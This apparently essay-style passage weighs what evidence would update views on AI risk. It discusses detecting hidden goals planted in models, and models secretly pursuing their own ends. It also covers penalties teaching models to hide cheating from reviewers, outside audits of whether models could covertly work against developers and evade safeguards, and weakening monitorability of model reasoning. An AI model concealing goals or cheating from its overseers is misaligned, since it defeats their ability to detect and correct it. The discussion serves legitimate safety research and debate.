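Yudkowsky and Soares should become more hopeful if researchers could predict a new kind of misbehavior from a model's internals before anyone saw it in a test. In a fair test of this ability, one team would plant a hidden goal in a model and another would find it without knowing what to look for, and they would then repeat this with much more capable models. If Cammarata's result holds and lets people do that, the alchemy comparison will be much weaker. It would also count against Yudkowsky and Soares's view if methods developed on one generation of models kept working on several later ones without redesign, since they expect the lessons to stop carrying over.

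They could reply that none of this evidence comes from a system able to defeat people, so it can't settle what such a system would do. This is true, but it means almost no observation could count against their position. They would need to say how many successful generations of AI systems should make them less worried.

People who expect known methods to be enough should worry more if new kinds of problems appear. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no concealment in its four incidents. One well-documented case of a model secretly working toward its own ends, in ordinary use rather than a staged test, would matter more than another hundred cases of recklessness. So would a finding that, as Christiano fears, penalties teach models to hide cheating faster than reviewers learn to detect it.

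ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. These outside reports could be more informative than the companies' own, but a failure to find covert behavior will mean little unless the assessors also show that they can detect it when it's there.

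The strongest evidence for the plan to automate alignment research would be an alignment method that an AI invented, that people could check, and that reduced misbehavior in tests the AI had never seen. OpenAI's original four-year timeline ends in July 2027.

Developers can already measure whether they can still follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI wants the first limit on more capable AI to depend mainly on this ability, but in its latest measurements the ability declined.
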